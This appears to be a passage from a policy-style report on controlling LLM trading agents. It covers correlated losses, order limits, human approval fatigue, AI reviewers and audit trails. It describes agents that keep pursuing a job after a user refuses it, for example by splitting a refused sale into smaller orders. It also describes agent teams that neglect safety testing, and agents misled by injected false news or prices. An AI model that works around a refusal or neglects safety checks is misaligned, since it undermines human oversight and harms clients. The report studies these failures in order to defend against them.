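In a separate test, the researchers fed the flexible agent false prices. On 22 October the prices of Microsoft and Apple appeared to crash, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the prices appeared to recover, and the agent sold everything. On the third day, the agent's reasoning still listed nine Apple shares it had sold the day before, and it made no trades. The researchers had not altered the agent's record of its holdings, so the agent introduced the error about the Apple shares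 itself.

Yan and colleagues conclude that flexible agents are more vulnerable to bad information, while fixed-sequence agents are more vulnerable to bad records of their own positions. The claim about position records has better support. They describe the fixed-sequence agent's 5.8% return with invented news as close to its normal result, but its normal return in the other tests was only about 1%. Without a run that used genuine news, it's hard to tell what effect the invented news had. The main results also cover a single month with no trading costs, and give no range across repeated runs. They show how a fault can spread, but the exact losses would probably differ in another month.

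The disturbances were deliberate, and outsiders who can alter an agent's information could cause similar failures. An ordinary software fault could also produce a false position reading, so a firm needs this kind of test even if it trusts everyone with access to its systems. It would make sense to disturb the market as well as the agent, as *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) does with stress tests for high trading costs, low liquidity, slow execution and fragile markets.

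Research systems often lack the basic controls that would contain these faults. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined academic trading systems and found that none of the released versions enforced a stop-loss outside the language model. A stop-loss closes a position once its losses reach a set level. The developers of one system, FinMem, had disabled its code for risk-averse behaviour. Commercial systems may be better, but a firm that builds on research code would have to add these controls itself.

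### Putting a number on the losses

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this method to agents. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though they write in a personal capacity. Their version is

expected harm = P × S × B

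P is the probability that the agent takes at least one harmful action. If each step has a probability h of being harmful and the agent takes T steps before anyone reviews its work, then

P = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

which is the earlier calculation for 50 steps turned around. S is the severity, after allowing for the share of the harm that the firm can undo:

S = magnitude × (1 − ψ), where ψ = chance of detecting the harm in time × chance of fixing it once detected

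B is the "blast radius", the amount of money, or the number of accounts or systems, that the action can reach.

For the rebalancing agent, suppose that h is 0.1% and T is 50, so P is about 4.9%. A harmful action loses 2% of the money within reach. The firm detects 80% of problems in time and can fix half of those, which makes ψ 0.4. If a daily limit keeps the agent's reach to $20 million, the expected harm per rebalancing is

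0.049 × (0.02 × 0.6) × $20 million ≈ $11,700

With no daily limit and a reach of $196 million, the expected harm would be about $115,000. The inputs are guesses, but the formula lets a manager compare controls. Halving the agent's reach halves the expected harm. Improving detection from 80% to 100% would reduce the harm by only a sixth, because the firm can still fix only half of what it finds.

Multiplying the average risk factors underestimates the expected loss when the factors get worse together. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, agents take 12 steps per session, and 3% of sessions come under attack. An attack raises the chance of a harmful step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share of the harm from 85% to 25%, and makes the blast radius 2.5 times as large. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true expected loss is $1,775. Attacked sessions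 account for 98% of the worst 1% of outcomes. A market crisis might have a similar effect without an attack, since data may arrive late just when staff are busiest and mistakes cost most.

A bank can hold capital against bad loans because money can make up for lost money. In their most ambitious claim, Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital can't make up for irreversible harm, such as leaked data or a payment that nobody can recall, so the firm has to make the harmful action impossible. They prove that if irreversible losses are large and frequent enough, no amount of review or reversibility will make the risk acceptable. In their example, a loss of at least $50,000 occurs in about 0.6% of sessions. The worst 1% of sessions must then lose an average of nearly $30,000, far above the $2,500 the firm will accept.

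The proof assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action, which is most of what it is meant to show. In practice, a person who must approve payments can sometimes stop a bad one. The paper's simulation allows for this and gives a more useful result. Even with heavy review, irreversible losses occurred in about 0.066% of sessions. Review reduces these losses, but the firm can eliminate them only by removing the agent's ability to cause them.

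A completed stock sale is partly reversible, because the firm can usually buy the shares back, though at a cost. The argument for prevention is strongest for payments and withdrawals, which are harder to reverse. An agent that only rebalances a portfolio doesn't need to send money to outside accounts, so the manager loses almost nothing by removing that ability.

### When many agents share a model

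Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents built on the same base model don't spread risk, because a fault in the model affects them all at once. A group of agents would spread risk if their errors were independent, just as an insurer can cover thousands of houses because the houses rarely burn down at the same time.

In the simulation, a single agent needs a buffer of $2,245 to cover its losses in 99% of sessions. With 256 independent agents, the buffer falls to $153 per agent, because some agents have good sessions while others have bad ones. When all 256 agents share one base model, it falls only to $782 per agent, so the group needs about $200,000 in total, compared with about $39,000 for independent agents.

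Even a weak connection between agents can have a large effect. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' losses and there are K agents, the standard deviation of the average loss, as a share of one agent's, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

This is about 6% with 256 independent agents but 32% if their correlation is just 0.1, and adding more agents then barely reduces it.

The size of the shared exposure in real markets is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee chose the strength of the connection in their simulation and describe all their numbers as illustrative. Two firms that rent the same model may give it different instructions, data and limits, which would make their errors less alike. But different models may share a weakness if their developers trained them on similar text. Researchers could test this by giving agents from several firms the same faulty data and counting how often they make the same mistake.

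Using models with different weaknesses may not stop agents from moving together. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents can do so without sharing a model if, under stress, they rely more on each other's behaviour. For example, agents that treat other traders' selling as a warning could all sell at once. This doesn't require the learned coordination found in the collusion experiments.

One proposal is to limit how much the financial system depends on any one base model. A single firm can't do that, but it can avoid the same problem in its own controls. If a second agent checks the first and both run on the same model, the firm shouldn't count them as two independent checks.

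### Controls that break a chain

Yan and colleagues recommend verifying the agent's record of its own state. In their experiment, they falsified the agent's position readings, but the true trades were still in a separate log that the agent didn't read. A program that compared the two would have found the fault at once. In the rebalancing example, the same program would subtract the $8 million sale from the manager's initial $24 million of the stock, leaving $16 million. When the database reported $24 million at 13:00, the program would detect the mismatch and stop the agent before the second sale.

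The program has to keep its own record outside the text that the language model works from, or a restart would wipe that record too. It will also raise some false alarms, because records can disagree for harmless reasons, such as a late broker report or a stock split. The firm therefore has to decide how large a difference it will tolerate and for how long.

A limit on the whole sequence can work even if every record is wrong in the same way. The $20 million daily limit was too loose to stop the unneeded sale because it covered the entire portfolio. A tighter limit would give each job its own budget. At the start of the day, ordinary software would calculate that the agent can sell up to $8 million of this stock, perhaps with a small allowance for price changes, and then deduct each order as the agent sends it. The 13:05 sale would then fail. But the budget depends on the opening figure,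 so an error there would carry through the day.

The effect of a limit depends on where in the chain it stops the agent. If the $20 million limit counted futures as well as shares, it would block the first $5 million futures order, because the agent had already sold $16 million of stock. This would prevent the margin call but leave the portfolio $8 million short of the stock with no hedge. The firm therefore needs someone to check the position after a block, as it does after using a kill switch.

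The usual protection against duplicate orders from retries is to give each order a unique identifier and have the receiving system reject any identifier it has already seen. If the agent resends an order because the confirmation got lost, the second copy has no effect. The software around the model should create the identifier from the job, the stock and the part of the sale, because the check doesn't work if the model makes up a new identifier for each attempt. The agent should also have to check an order's status before it can send a replacement.

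Comparing the contents of orders is less reliable. A check that blocks two identical sales within a minute may stop a legitimate second order, and it will miss a duplicate if the agent changes the amount from $5 million to $4.9 million. Unique identifiers also miss some duplicates. After the restart in the rebalancing example, the agent starts what looks like a new sale rather than retrying a lost order. Only the job's budget or the comparison of records would show that the work was already finished.

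Making steps reversible is harder in trading than in most office work. An agent can redraft a list of trades freely, so it should finish its queries and calculations, and have the software check the full list, before it sends the first order. After that, the firm can cancel any order that hasn't executed, but undoing a completed sale means buying the shares back. At a cost of 20 basis points each way, selling $8 million of a hard-to-trade stock and buying it back costs $32,000, even if the price hasn't moved.

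The firm also has to notice the mistake while still cheap to fix. The false police tip was submitted on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal. A trading firm that compares its records every evening would find the unneeded sale much sooner, but it would still have to buy the shares back at the next day's price.

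## Why human approval weakens as people rely on the agent

The usual safeguard against an agent's mistakes is a person who approves its orders. That person needs enough information to recognise a bad order, the skill and time to judge it, and the authority to refuse it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), in draft guidance from June 2026, adds that reviewers need an incentive to intervene. That incentive can be weak, because people complain when a trader delays a portfolio rebalancing by holding up a good order, but often nobody else knows when she stops a bad one.

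A firm can have all of this in place when it first deploys an agent and lose most of it within months, while the approval log looks the same.

### Seventy-two seconds per order

Suppose the asset manager extends its rebalancing agent to other portfolios, and one trader has to approve 400 orders in an eight-hour day. If she does nothing else and takes no breaks, she has

(8 × 60 × 60) ÷ 400 = 72 seconds per order

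In that time she can check the stock, the size and the price, but she probably can't read the news behind the order or find out whether the position database is up to date.

If one order in 200 is wrong, a trader who reviews 400 orders a day will see two wrong orders a day on average, or ten in a five-day week. She will let one through each week if she catches 90% of them, and seven if she catches 30%.

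Wrong orders are also rare enough to make careful reading feel pointless. On about one day in seven, all 400 orders are correct (0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). False alarms give the trader another reason to object less. If she objects to just 2% of the good orders, she makes about eight mistaken objections a day and catches, on average, at most two real errors, so at least four in five of her objections are unfounded.

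A more accurate agent may not help as much as the firm expects, because the trader's catch rate can fall as errors become rarer.

| Agent's error rate | Trader's catch rate | Wrong orders approved per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 in 200 | 30% | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 1.4 |

If the agent becomes five times as accurate but the trader's catch rate drops from 90% to 30%, more wrong orders get through. These figures are hypothetical, but something similar has happened in recruitment. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened CVs less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much.

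### Why attention fades

One reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, the habit of deferring to the machine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related bias called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approval screen encourages anchoring because the trader sees a proposal to sell 98,000 shares and can approve it without working out how many she would have sold.

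Repeated requests also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, have identified this as a core weakness of confirmation prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that repeated approval among software practitioners may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving. A long record of approvals at a trading firm therefore may not mean that its traders have come to trust the agent.

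*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment on permission prompts. Participants who reviewed an agent's actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond its task (40%). Another group wrote permission rules beforehand and approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the rules referred to them. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the rules had already filtered what the second group saw. Even at the first group's lower rate, a trader would approve about four in ten wrong orders.

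Some prompts leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how AI agents handled users' files, and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some cases involved both. These reports can't show how often review succeeds, because people rarely report a mistake they prevented. An order screen can also be uninformative if it shows the size of a sale but not that the agent sold the same stock two hours earlier.

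A clear explanation can make a bad order harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and in which experienced developers assumed a coding agent would do what its plan described. If a false news item prompts the agent to sell, the agent's explanation will probably be clear and relevant even though it is wrong.

People who rely on the agent also lose skill over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. A trader who no longer sells hard-to-trade stocks herself will gradually lose her sense of what price is reasonable, and new staff may never develop that sense.

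A user's refusal also may not stop an agent from pursuing the same job. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request. If a trader refuses a $5 million sale, the agent may propose two sales of $2.5 million, and she has to refuse again. A refusal should therefore apply to the whole job until someone lifts it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and warns that this can happen long before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's data on its own agents, cited in the Singapore Consensus, suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so oversight may change with experience instead of simply declining. That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, whose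 work a user can often undo, but it is less reassuring for a trading agent whose orders fill within seconds.

### Experiments with investors

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By this definition, a trader who approves a good order without reading it hasn't over-relied, even though she should have checked it. The definitions are still useful for experiments because researchers can count both kinds of mistake.

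Investors partly follow AI advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, chosen at random, and could revise the portfolio.

The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The two groups' average final positions differed by about 0.37, so about 37% of the difference in advice carried over into the portfolios. If one recommendation had put 60% of the money in risky products and the other 20%, the groups' average shares in risky products would have differed by about 15 percentage points.

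Most participants (81%) changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average they went about halfway. A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect, which counts against the idea that explanations always make people more compliant. But the explanations were fixed paragraphs from GPT-4-era models, and participants couldn't ask questions. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people adjusted too far towards an AI's predictions, especially when the predictions came with explanations.

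In the study by Choi and colleagues, two models given the same product information produced very different advice, and participants moved towards whichever advice they received. The two groups took different amounts of risk, with no detectable difference in their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk. Because neither recommendation was simply wrong, the study measured influence rather than over-reliance.

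Yang and colleagues ran a field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks. A machine-learning model produced advice about investing in personal loans, and bankers could change it before it went to customers. The bankers changed the kind of advice customers received but did not lower its average quality. Customers followed this advice more closely than advice from the AI alone, particularly on riskier investments, and made more money as a result.

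The researchers attribute most of this effect to emotional trust in a human source. Customers didn't seem to believe that the banker and the AI together gave better advice. If the bankers had approved bad advice without reading it, the same trust could have increased the customers' losses. An approval step can therefore make people later in the process less careful, whether or not the approver caught any errors.

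People can also lose out by relying too little on AI advice. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, participants who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better than the recommendation in every respect moved less towards the AI's advice. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) simulated households that followed advice from language models and found that they would hold more diversified shares and save more, with nearly all having a savings buffer above $10,000 by the age of 30. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice in full, whereas the Korean participants typically moved only halfway towards it.

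### Professional desks

Gong argues that an investment manager's legal duty to clients limits how much an agent can do alone, since most portfolio decisions still need explicit human approval. A professional desk also has advantages a retail user lacks, including a risk team, order limits and people who know the market. Its main difficulty is the amount it has to review. In 2022, a Citigroup trader had the skill to recognise a $444 billion order as absurd, but overrode a long list of warnings without reading it all.

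Professional judgement can also make a good system worse. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) combined two AI systems that select stocks, then added the views of human analysts as a third input. The best Sharpe ratio fell from 1.09 to 0.11, and every version with the analysts did worse than the market. The analysts may have overreacted in volatile periods and reversed their positions too quickly. Their opinions were used to build the portfolios, not to veto an AI's choices, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would have caught an obvious error. It does suggest asking reviewers to look for specific faults, such as a stale position or a duplicate sale, instead of asking whether they like the trade.

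None of these experiments had professional traders approve a live agent's orders. The most relevant evidence comes from software developers, who also supervise agents in their own field. However, developers can often run the code before accepting it, while traders have no equivalent way to test a sale.

### Retail users

A retail user may have to approve only three or four orders a day, so time per order is less of a problem. The user is more likely to lack the skill to judge the order, or to be at work when the request arrives. No independent person checks the decision. The user can also often avoid the requests by authorising the agent to trade without approval, as eligible Interactive Brokers clients now can.

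Some people think less human control is an improvement. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) argues that agents can stick to position sizes and loss limits better than people can. It says that 74–89% of retail traders lose money because of overconfidence, fatigue and "revenge trades" made to win back losses. The paper advocates such agents, and its explanation is open to question, since trading costs and bad strategies also cause losses. Still, a customer who repeatedly overrides a sensible limit would be better off with less control.

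This argument applies to limits that software enforces, and only if the customer chose good ones. It applies much less to the agent's own judgement about what to buy. A broker could let customers set loss limits in advance, with a one-day delay before anyone can loosen them, and still let customers stop the agent at any time. Stopping should be easy because stopping a good agent out of fear usually loses a customer less money than being unable to stop a bad one.

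### Should a person approve every action?

Supervisors disagree about how much weight to put on human approval. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that firms retaining overall accountability was more important, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). The following month, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech on AI and financial stability, that relying on a person to approve all agent actions "is unlikely to be realistic".

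Some firms share this view. At industry meetings in late 2025, participants told the Bank of England that agents challenged the whole idea of a human in the loop. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of an advisory group said much the same in June and suggested more wargaming, which means simulating bad outcomes to see how a system responds. These were the members' own views, and firms that want to deploy agents have an interest in fewer approval steps.

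In its June draft, the FSB accepts that real-time human monitoring becomes less practical as agents multiply, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. But the draft also lists human approval for large transactions among its controls. In the final version, published in October, the FSB calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. The FSB's practices aren't binding.

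The two positions are closer than they sound, because Breeden was talking about all actions and the FSB about some. They differ more on what approval is for. Accountability gives a senior manager a reason to build good controls, but it doesn't stop a particular bad order, whereas approval can if the reviewer is attentive. If she isn't, the firm is paying for a step that won't catch bad orders, and it can blame a junior employee for them.

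Reviewing only large orders would give the trader more time for each one. If 40 of the 400 daily orders are above the size threshold, she has 12 minutes per order. But if small orders are wrong as often as large ones, she never sees nine of the ten wrong orders each week. That may be acceptable if those orders are cheap to reverse and a cumulative limit covers them. The threshold won't work if the agent can split a large order into pieces below it.

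Another option is to change what people approve. The Asian Banker describes a bank whose fraud detection system monitors more than 80 million signals a day. An agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts approve each rule before it goes live, so they don't have to approve decisions about individual payments. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, though the agent may not have caused the entire drop.

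A trading firm could similarly have the trader approve each portfolio's full list of trades before the agent starts trading. With ten portfolios a day, she would have 48 minutes for each, and could see that the agent planned to sell half the portfolio. Software would then hold the agent to the approved amounts and send any trade that departs from them back to her. The trader could still miss a mistake in the plan, and someone has to decide how far the agent may depart from it when prices move.

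### Can another AI do the checking?

An AI reviewer can read the news behind every order and compare the order with the day's trades in far less than 72 seconds, and its reviews don't get worse from boredom. The Asian Banker reports that the FSB, in a draft, expects firms to need AI monitoring as the number of agents grows. It also reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

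How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose the agent proposes ten wrong orders a week and a trader catches 90% of them, so one gets through. If the firm adds an AI reviewer that also catches 90%, and the two miss errors independently, only one gets through every ten weeks. But the trader may check less carefully because the AI has already checked. If her catch rate falls to 30%, 0.7 wrong orders get through each week, which is only slightly better than when she worked alone. If the AI reviewer also tends to make the same mistakes as the agent and catches only half of the errors, 3.5 get through each week, which is worse than the careful trader alone.

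Agents may also check less when they work in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all built on Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

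In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict from one task how a team will do on another.

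The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the program.

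Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each group member leaves a problem to someone else. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it if they did. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Accounting for differences in testing, discovery and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

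These agents were writing software, not approving trades, and all came from one developer. A team of trading agents could easily have the same weakness, though. For example, one agent might check the news, another the price and a third the order size, while none checks whether the portfolio needed the sale. A firm that uses AI reviewers should make one of them responsible for the whole job, give it the power to stop every order, and let it read the broker's records directly. The firm should also test whether that reviewer works, because calling an agent a reviewer in its prompt doesn't ensure that it reviews well.

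### Testing the person and the agent together

Model risk management tests the model. If e is the share of the agent's orders that are wrong and c is the share of wrong orders that the reviewer catches, the share of all orders that are wrong and go through is

e × (1 − c)

Validators can estimate e before the agent goes live, although testing an agent is difficult. They don't normally measure c, and they can't treat it as fixed, because it depends on the agent's accuracy, the number of orders and how long the reviewer has been doing the job.

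The override records that banks already keep don't show how many of an agent's errors a reviewer misses. Suppose two traders each correctly reject three orders a week. If one trader's agent makes ten errors a week and the other's makes three, the first trader misses seven and the second misses none, but their override records are identical. The FSB draft suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations. That is a sensible place to start, but a reviewer might also approve every recommendation because the agent was right.

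A firm can measure c by seeding errors, which means adding orders it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer stops. The orders should look like the agent's real mistakes, such as a sale based on an old position, a duplicate with a slightly different amount, or a purchase justified by a false news story. Software has to keep any that the reviewer approves from reaching the market and from entering the agent's records, or the test could start a chain of its own.

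With four seeded errors a day, the firm would have 100 after 25 trading days. If the trader catches 60, her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. At a 60% catch rate, about four of the ten real errors each week would get through. The firm should also count how many good orders she rejects, since she could catch every error by rejecting every order.

Seeding four extra errors a day triples the number of wrong orders the trader sees, from two to six, which may make her more alert than usual and so distort the result. Seeding one a day would distort it less, but the test would need 100 trading days to reach the same precision. Telling staff that the tests exist is fairer than running them in secret and may also improve their attention. If it does, the firm should keep running the tests permanently.

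The results are more useful if the firm varies one condition at a time. It could give some traders 200 orders a day instead of 400, or hide the agent's explanation until they have made an initial judgement. If traders miss the stale position whatever the workload, the screen probably lacks the information they need. If they miss it only in the afternoon, they probably need a break. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, adding deliberate pauses at important decisions, and preserving people's practical skills. A seeded-error test would show whether any of these measures raises the catch rate enough to justify its cost.

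The firm should also compare the agent alone, the trader alone, and the two together on the same set of orders. If the trader stops few errors and rejects many good orders, the firm may do better to remove the approval step and tighten the order limits. Retail brokers could run a similar test with simulated orders before letting a customer approve real ones. Customers will probably read orders more carefully when they have just signed up than after a month of good trades, so the broker would have to repeat the test.

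## Why a trade is hard to trace back to its reasons

When a bad order gets past the reviewer, the firm has to work out why the agent sent it. In the rebalancing example, the agent made an unneeded sale at 13:05 because the position database was out of date. Suppose the agent split that sale into orders of $5 million and $3 million, and the firm investigates the $5 million order that evening.

A log records what happened, for example that the agent asked for the position, received a figure of $24 million, and sent an order to sell 100,000 shares at about $50. A replay runs the agent again under the same conditions to see whether it does the same thing. An explanation identifies what caused the order, meaning what would have had to be different for the agent not to send it.

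A complete log doesn't guarantee that a firm can reproduce a trade. Suppose an agent sells after a database returns an outdated figure for its position. By the evening the database has been updated and returns $8 million, so the agent won't sell when the firm reruns it. If the firm feeds it the old figure instead, the agent may well sell again, but that wouldn't explain why it sold. If the agent had also read a gloomy news story about the company, it may have sold because of the position, the story or both, and an exact rerun would repeat the order without showing which.

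### What the rules already record

US brokers report orders in exchange-listed shares and options to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database for regulators. The SEC describes its contents as "customer and order event information", which covers who placed an order and how brokers routed, changed, cancelled or executed it. SEC Rule 17a-3 also requires a broker to keep a memorandum of each customer order, including its terms, the account, the times and the people responsible. Rule 17a-4 generally requires the broker to keep these memoranda for three years.

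If the asset manager is a registered investment adviser, Rule 204-2 requires it to record who recommended each trade and who placed the order. The rule assumes both are people. If the agent sent an order by itself, the manager would presumably name whoever is in charge of the agent.

Recent changes in the US have mostly reduced the data available. The audit trail is expensive, and the SEC puts its 2025 budget at about $249 million. In September 2025 the agency relaxed its requirements for linking the stages of an order's life by the next trading day, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements*. In March 2026 it let the exchanges and other bodies that run the trail delete data more than three years old. The SEC estimates in a 2026 press release that this and related changes will save $50 million to $70 million a year. In April 2026 it asked for comments on the trail's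 purpose, design and scope, according to Deloitte's *SEC Requests Feedback on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

EU transaction reports are more useful for tracing an agent's trades because they identify algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), usually called RTS 22, sets the rules for these reports. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the one that determined how to execute it. If RTS 22 applied to the $5 million sale, field 57 would hold the agent's code and field 59 might hold the code of the algorithm that split up the order.

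Each of these codes must be unique to a set of computer code or a trading strategy, but RTS 22 predates language-model agents and doesn't address whether new instructions or a new model release creates a new strategy. A firm might therefore keep the same code for an agent whose behaviour has changed several times. If a person and an algorithm both take part in execution, the firm reports only the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance.

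A retail client's agent may not appear in the transaction report. A broker has to fill in field 57 only for trading decisions it makes for its own account or under a client's mandate to manage the client's money. If a client connects her own agent to her account, the decision counts as hers.

ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) proposed no changes to fields 57 and 59. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026) recommended a single reporting system for several sets of rules, which could start in the second half of 2031 at the earliest, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*. Until then, ESMA wants supervisors to stop prioritising a short list of optional fields, which doesn't include these two. Firms will still have to keep records for five years, although ESMA intends to reduce the default period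 for correcting old reports to three years.

The UK has gone further in simplifying its rules, and the FCA expects the changes to save firms more than £100 million a year (*PS26/15*, 2026). From April 2028, trading venues will be able to report that a person made a decision without identifying them (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting*, 2026).

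None of these reporting rules specifically requires a firm to keep the agent's instructions, the documents it read, its memory, the model version, the results of its tool calls or the options it rejected. The kind of model documentation SR 26-2 describes wouldn't provide these records, because it covers how a model works in general, not how it reached a particular decision.

FINRA comes closer. It encourages firms to consider keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). For agents, it also suggests tracking actions and decisions. A firm could follow these suggestions and still leave a lot unrecorded, because a "prompt" might mean only the trader's request or everything the software sent to the model, including the $24 million figure.

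### A full record of one order

Here is what a full provenance record for the $5 million sale might contain, and how much of it the firm could get if it rents the language model from a vendor.

| Field | Entry for the sale | Available with a vendor's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Sell 100,000 shares at about $50; sent at 13:05; unique identifier | Yes |
| Goal and authority | Rebalance cheaply by the close; set by the portfolio manager; $5 million cap per order | Yes |
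| Instructions | Full text of the agent's standing instructions, version 14 | The firm's own text, but not any that the vendor adds |
| Model | Name and exact release of the language model | The name, but no proof of what actually ran |
| Settings | Degree of randomness and other options | What the firm requested, but not always what the vendor used |
| Memory | Empty since the noon restart; no mention of the 11:00 sales | Yes |
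| Documents | Copy of one news story, with its source and time | Yes, unless the vendor's own search tool found it |
| Tool results | Position of $24 million, returned at 13:00 from data last updated before 11:00 | Yes |
| Written reasoning | The holding is $8 million above target, so sell the excess | Often only a summary |
| Rejected options | Wait an hour; sell a different stock first | Only those that the model wrote down and the vendor released |
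| Checks | Passed the order cap, price collar and daily limit | Yes |
| Approval | Trader's name, time spent, and a copy of her screen | Yes |
| Outcome | Filled at 13:06 at an average of $49.98 | Yes |
| Inside the model | Parameters, training data and internal calculations | No |

The log entries for the memory and the age of the position data reveal the mistake. If the log recorded the $24 million but not when it was last updated, the agent would appear to have responded sensibly to a normal figure. The database's owner might recover the update time later, but only if the database keeps its own history.

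Vendors have reasons to withhold a model's full reasoning. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) note that competitors could train their own models on it and that it sometimes includes dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. A trading firm wouldn't normally qualify, although its regulator might. The firm could avoid depending on a vendor for access by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. It would then have almost everything in the table except the training data, but it still couldn't tell why the model made a sale by reading its billions of parameters.

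The firm also has to organise the records it keeps. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents develop trading strategies. An AI auditor searched the records of 44 runs for specific pieces of evidence. It found all of them when the files were arranged by stage and linked to each other, 43.2% when it had the same files without that arrangement, and 27.6% when it had only the final files. All 44 decisions could be replayed from the organised records, and none from the other two sets.

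These replays reused the saved proposal from the agent that judged each strategy and reran only the validation and backtesting, so they show that the records were good enough to reconstruct the decision, but not that the agent would have made the same proposal again.

### Why a rerun may not match

Language models usually involve some randomness. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one partly by chance. Suppose this leads the agent to sell in 90% of runs and wait in the other 10%. The chance that three runs all agree is

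0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%

Khatchadourian (2026) calculates in *Replayable Financial Agents* that the chance of all runs matching falls to about 43% with eight runs. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that anything has changed. A single match is also weak evidence, because an agent that sells only half the time would still reproduce a sale half the time.

A firm can turn off the randomness in a model's output, and this works well on the firm's own hardware. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites one study in which rerunning a model with fixed settings reproduced more than 98% of its tokens, and another that achieved exact repetition on a fixed type of chip. But a firm that rents its model doesn't choose the chips. Vendors also process many customers' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences, and these can change a close decision between selling and waiting.

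The vendor can also change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing the name the firm sees. Even if the vendor announces every change, it will eventually retire the old version. A regulator may ask about a trade from four years ago, and by then the firm could be unable to rerun the model behind it, even with every record kept.

Changed data causes a different problem. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the software supplies saved results. Saved results work only while the agent makes the same tool calls. If it looks up a different stock the second time, the software has no saved result to return, so someone has to decide in advance how to handle that case.

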